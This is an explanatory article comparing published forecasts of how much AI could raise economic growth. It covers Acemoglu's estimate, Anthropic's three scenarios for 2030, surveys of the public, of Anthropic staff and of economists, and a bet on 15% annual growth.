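| OECD, June 2025 | US and similar economies, ten years | Labour productivity, 0.4–1.3 extra points a year | 2.4–3.3% | 1.3–1.4 times |
| Goldman Sachs, March 2023 | US, ten years after wide adoption | Labour productivity, 1.5 extra points a year | 3.5% | 1.4 times |
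| Moll and Imas, September 2026 | Advanced economies, 10–15 years | GDP growth | 4–5% | 1.5–1.6 times |
| Amodei, February 2026 | No date | GDP growth | 10–15% | 2.6–4 times |
| Korinek and Suh, March 2024 | Simulation with full automation within 20 years | Output growth | 18% | 5.2 times |
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | The decade ahead | Economic growth | 30% or more | 13.8 times or more |
| *GATE*, March 2025 | World, by 2035 | GWP growth | 30% | 13.8 times |
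| Douglas, 2026 | The 2030s | Doublings of the economy | 15–100% | 4–1,024 times |

Douglas's forecast covers a wide range of growth rates because the advice doesn't specify how often output would double. Moll and Imas read it as 100% growth a year. But two doublings in a decade would require only 15% growth a year, the top of Amodei's range.

Moll and Imas recommend thinking about levels before growth rates. Growth of 4.7% a year would make people twice as rich in 15 years, 16.6% would make them ten times as rich, and 30% about 51 times. Moll and Imas suspect that most people would forecast much lower growth if they were first asked how rich they expect to become. The question is a useful check on careless forecasts, but the answers aren't independent evidence, because people's sense of how rich they could become comes from living with slow growth.

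AI Frontiers puts the range of published forecasts at 0.1% to 30% additional growth a year. The two ends aren't very comparable, because Acemoglu estimated American total factor productivity, while *GATE* simulates world output with close to ideal investment. Cunningham notes that *GATE*'s lead author, Ege Erdil, wrote that he did not personally expect American growth to average 30% over the next ten years.

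### How Acemoglu gets 0.7%

Acemoglu estimates that about 20% of American tasks are exposed to AI, and that companies will find it profitable to automate 23% of those within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. He estimates that automating a task saves 27% of its labour cost. Since labour is a little over half of total costs, total factor productivity would rise by about 0.7% over the ten years.

Each number is open to dispute, and changes to several of them multiply. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula with their own reading of the evidence and got 0.68 percentage points a year, almost ten times Acemoglu's estimate. Acemoglu's exposure figure comes from a study done in 2023, when AI could do far less. In July 2026, Acemoglu and more than 200 others signed an open letter about preparing for an economic transformation "larger than the Industrial Revolution", according to Fortune's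 *Anthropic’s new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026). That is a reason not to treat the 2024 estimate as Acemoglu's current view, although signing the letter doesn't commit anyone to a growth rate.

### The Anthropic Institute's three scenarios

Korinek and colleagues use similar arithmetic in their model of the American economy up to 2030. They start from AI use in mid-2026 and choose three sets of values for 2030.

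| | Mid-2026 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that AI can affect, share of all tasks | 14% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How much of that work people use AI for | 10% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain where they use it | 35–57% | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI's work that it does without a person | – | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per 100 automated | – | 50 | 25 | 0 |
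| **GDP in 2030, compared with no AI** | – | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| **GDP growth in the year to January 2030** | – | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| **Unemployment in 2030** | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

The first three rows determine most of the gain in productivity. Approximately,

increase in TFP = labour share × share of tasks × use × gain per task

where the gain is in natural logarithms. For the extreme scenario this is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8, or about 14%, and the full model gives 13.4%. None of the three inputs is more than three times as large in the extreme scenario as in the modest one, but their product is 20 times as large. This explains much of the range in economists' forecasts. People who differ only moderately on each question can end up very far apart on growth.

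The rest of the increase in GDP comes from investment. In the extreme scenario, the capital stock is 56% larger in 2030 than it would be without AI. GDP would be only 21% above the no-AI path if investors were much slower to respond to higher returns, and 43% above it if they supplied any amount of capital at today's return. Owners of capital receive all of the additional income, so workers as a group earn about what they would have without AI.

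The 15.4% is also a logarithmic rate, equivalent to ordinary annual growth of 16.6%, and applies only to the final year. Growth in the extreme scenario averages about 10% a year between mid-2026 and 2030. Nearly all the difference between the scenarios appears after 2027, so slow growth this year does not rule out any of them.

Korinek and colleagues call the scenarios illustrations, not predictions, and give them no probabilities. They assume that AI affects only cognitive occupations, which employ 62% of workers. Their model leaves out rapid progress in robotics, which is largely why it stops at 2030. It also leaves out the feedback loop in which AI research speeds itself up.

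These omissions mean that the extreme scenario is not an upper limit, and they also show what a longer boom would need. Suppose AI did unlimited amounts of all cognitive work and everyone moved to the other 38% of work. With Korinek and colleagues' elasticity of 0.5, Erdil and Besiroglu's formula for work reserved for humans gives a sevenfold rise in output, which is less than eight years of growth at 30%. To sustain 30% for longer, an economy would need robots, many new ideas, or an easier way to replace human work than the model assumes.

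Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* reports that the economists who reviewed a draft were also divided. Some considered the extreme scenario a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated what was already visible in the data. More than one argued that the model might underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress.

### What the public and Anthropic's staff expect

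In August 2026 Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 American adults. They asked when AI would be able to do each of eight tasks as well as a skilled professional, from writing routine emails to making a Nobel-level scientific discovery. They then asked how widely people would use AI, how much time it would save, whether it would work alone, and how long it would take workers who lost their jobs to AI to find new ones.

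The median respondent expected AI to be able to do six of the eight tasks by 2030, people to use it for 40% of what it could do, and tasks that suit AI to take a third less time. Putting each respondent's answers into the model gives a median GDP gain of 8.6% by 2030 and growth of 5.3%, close to the substantial scenario. Anthropic reports that about 10% of respondents gave answers in line with the extreme scenario.

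Korinek and colleagues didn't ask about GDP, so this is not quite a public forecast of 5% growth. The result covers only the 3,259 people who answered every question. The model's other settings, such as how easily investors can add capital, also come from the substantial scenario, which moves the results closer to that scenario.

*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's employees expect much more from AI than the public does. Among employees, 91% expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. More than half of employees, but only 5% of American workers, think AI will be able to do at least 80% of their own current work by then. Among people who use AI at work, 59% of Anthropic's employees and 26% of the public say it cuts the time a task takes to a quarter or less.

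Moll and Imas suspect that AI insiders forecast very fast growth because they extrapolate from their immediate surroundings to the whole economy. The survey fits this explanation. Writing software at an AI company is about the most favourable use of AI there is, and most of the economy is not like that. But the staff may also simply see new capabilities earlier than other people, and so reach correct forecasts sooner.

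### The $44 trillion figure

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, used the extreme scenario in a speech at the annual meetings of the IMF and World Bank in Bangkok on 17 October 2026. He said one of the company's models projected American output of $44 trillion by 2030, against just over $30 trillion now, according to Reuters' *Anthropic’s Clark says AI’s impact accelerating quickly* (2026). He acknowledged that this "sounds very outlandish" but said it followed from the technology continuing to improve. A Chinese report, 财联社's *Anthropic联合创始人：AI有望令美国GDP提升近50% 但恐超出人类掌控* (2026), adds that the forecast holds only under certain conditions.

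The $44 trillion scenario requires people to adopt AI very quickly and let it do nearly all of its work alone. AI also continues to spread in the other two scenarios, but output reaches only $34.1 trillion and $36.3 trillion. Without AI, the model would still put output at about $33.5 trillion, so AI accounts for about $11 trillion of the $14 trillion increase.

Clark supported the figure by pointing out that AI is greatly speeding up scientific discovery, and said that such growth would require new industries and inventions. That may be true of the real economy, but in the model's extreme scenario, which reaches $44 trillion, almost all the growth comes from doing existing cognitive work with more machines and fewer people. Additional research raises the stock of ideas by just 0.6%.

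### Surveys of economists

The most detailed survey of experts is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. Between October 2025 and February 2026, the institute surveyed 69 economists, 52 experts from AI companies and policy organisations, 38 "superforecasters" with excellent forecasting records, and 401 members of the public. They forecast American GDP growth and other statistics for 2030 and 2050, first based on the AI progress they expected and then assuming rapid progress.

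The working paper *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports in its abstract a median forecast of 2.5% annual growth in every group, half a percentage point above typical official and private forecasts for the medium term. When asked directly about growth, members of the public therefore gave a median answer less than half the rate that Anthropic's model calculated from the public's views about AI. The surveys took place at different times, but the gap suggests that many people expect impressive AI and ordinary growth.

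The economists seem to expect the same. On average, they gave a 14% chance to the rapid scenario, in which AI in 2030 runs companies as well as a capable chief executive and robots do nearly all household and industrial tasks faster than people. Their median forecast for that scenario was only 3.5% annual growth, a rate the United States last achieved over a decade in 1992–2001. Their 80% range for growth in 2050 under the same scenario was 1% to 7%.

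A low figure makes sense for 2030 because there would have been little time to build the robots. It is much harder to justify for 2050, when robots could have been building more robots for 20 years. Most of the growth models in earlier sections would give far higher growth under those conditions. Some economists expected that power stations and factories would take too long to build, or that an ageing population and trade wars would offset the gains. Others allowed for war or social collapse. InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it* (2026) reports that the researchers suspected participants had relied too heavily on past growth rates, which the survey displayed prominently.

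The Kent Clark Center at the University of Chicago asked a panel of leading American economists whether they agreed that adopting AI would bring "a substantial increase" in the growth of real income per person in the United States and Western Europe over the next ten years. Acemoglu saw huge uncertainty, because AI applications take time to perfect and large organisations are slow to adopt them. Chad Syverson expected substantial gains, but thought that statistics would understate them at first. Pete Klenow said that stock market investors seemed to expect an increase. The centre put the same question to its European panel. Its earlier survey, *AI and Productivity Growth*, covered the two decades after the next ten years, and whether AI would matter more than the internet had.

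These questions are of little use for judging the chance of 30% growth, because nobody defined "substantial". An economist who expects growth to rise from 2% to 3% could agree, and so could Aschenbrenner. A Financial Times survey of 94 economists in October 2026 has the same limitation. According to the Chinese site Huxiu, 54% expected many or nearly all of the G20 economies to gain significantly from AI within ten years.

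Forecasters expect nothing unusual over the next year or two. Econbrowser's *FT-Booth Survey* (2026) reports that the typical macroeconomist surveyed on 30 November 2026 expected ordinary growth to continue and thought a recession most likely to start in 2029 or later. Respondents considered a collapse in AI spending the most likely cause of a recession.

### The bet on 15% growth

In August 2026, five people bet on whether US real GDP per person would grow by at least 15% in a single year by the end of 2033. Under the terms given in Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth*, growth is measured from the previous peak, as in Erdil and Besiroglu's definition of explosive growth.

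| Side | Stakes | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Growth will reach 15% | William MacAskill $10,000, Samuel Albanie $25,000, Tom Cohen $25,000 | $60,000 |
| It will not | Benjamin Moll $40,000, Andrew Ho $200,000 | $240,000 |

At these odds, the bet breaks even if the chance of such growth is 60/300, or 20%. MacAskill's side presumably puts the chance above 20% and Moll's side below it. MacAskill, Albanie and Cohen would collect their winnings in a richer world, where the money might matter less to them, so they may need more than a 20% chance to find the bet attractive.

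American output last grew as fast as 15% a year during the Second World War, but that is only half of 30%, and for one country in one year. The Anthropic model's extreme scenario would just about reach 15%, with growth of roughly 16% per person in the final year. So a win for MacAskill's side would support Amodei's forecast much more than Aschenbrenner's.

### Patel and Erdil on AI's abilities

In November 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel said he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030 (Patel 2026, *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*). Earlier that year, he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away.

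Two weeks later, Patel hosted a discussion between Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) writes that they differed mainly on the chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil put it at around 20% and Kokotajlo above 50%. For 2027, Kokotajlo expects superintelligence, while Erdil expects robots that can fold laundry at roughly human speed. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

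These forecasts are about what AI will be able to do, not GDP, and they may deserve some weight on AI's capabilities. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts of AI's capabilities with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters underestimated progress the most, and AI experts also underestimated it. Only the leaders of AI companies were generally too optimistic. Advances they predicted within six months typically took six to 18 months.

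Todd's comparison is a reason to think the economists' 14% probability of rapid AI progress was too low. But better forecasts of AI progress alone would not have changed their growth forecasts much, because they expected only 3.5% growth even if progress was rapid. Predicting AI's abilities is also a different skill from predicting their effect on output, so the comparison doesn't justify replacing the economists' growth forecasts with Amodei's.

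### Which forecasts conflict

Moll and Imas's baseline of 4–5% covers only the next 10 to 15 years, so it is compatible with Erdil and Besiroglu's roughly even odds of explosive growth this century. It may also be compatible with Patel's forecast, if companies and governments take a decade or more to put very capable AI to work. Erdil's own two numbers are compatible because he can think that *GATE* describes a possible economy and still expect full automation only around 2040.

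Some of the other differences come from what each figure includes. Acemoglu's 0.7% leaves out the investment that higher productivity would attract, while *GATE*'s 30% includes a great deal of investment. Jones and Tonetti's slow and fast simulations use different assumptions about how quickly machines improve.

Moll and Imas contradict Aschenbrenner, whose 30% refers to the decade ahead. They probably also contradict Douglas, because nearly all of the 2030s falls within the 15 years they cover. Whether they contradict Amodei depends on when he expects 10–15% growth. If AI transformed growth in 2036, MacAskill would have lost the bet, but Douglas could still be right about the doublings.

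The widest disagreement is between growth models and the economists in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, because differences in dates and measures can't explain it. For an economy in which machines can do nearly all industrial work, the models show output growing at tens of per cent a year or faster, while the median economist expected 3.5%. Potlogea and Ho admit that *GATE* surely misses some important bottlenecks. But they warn that anyone who keeps adding bottlenecks until the results look reasonable may only be forcing the model to give the expected answer.
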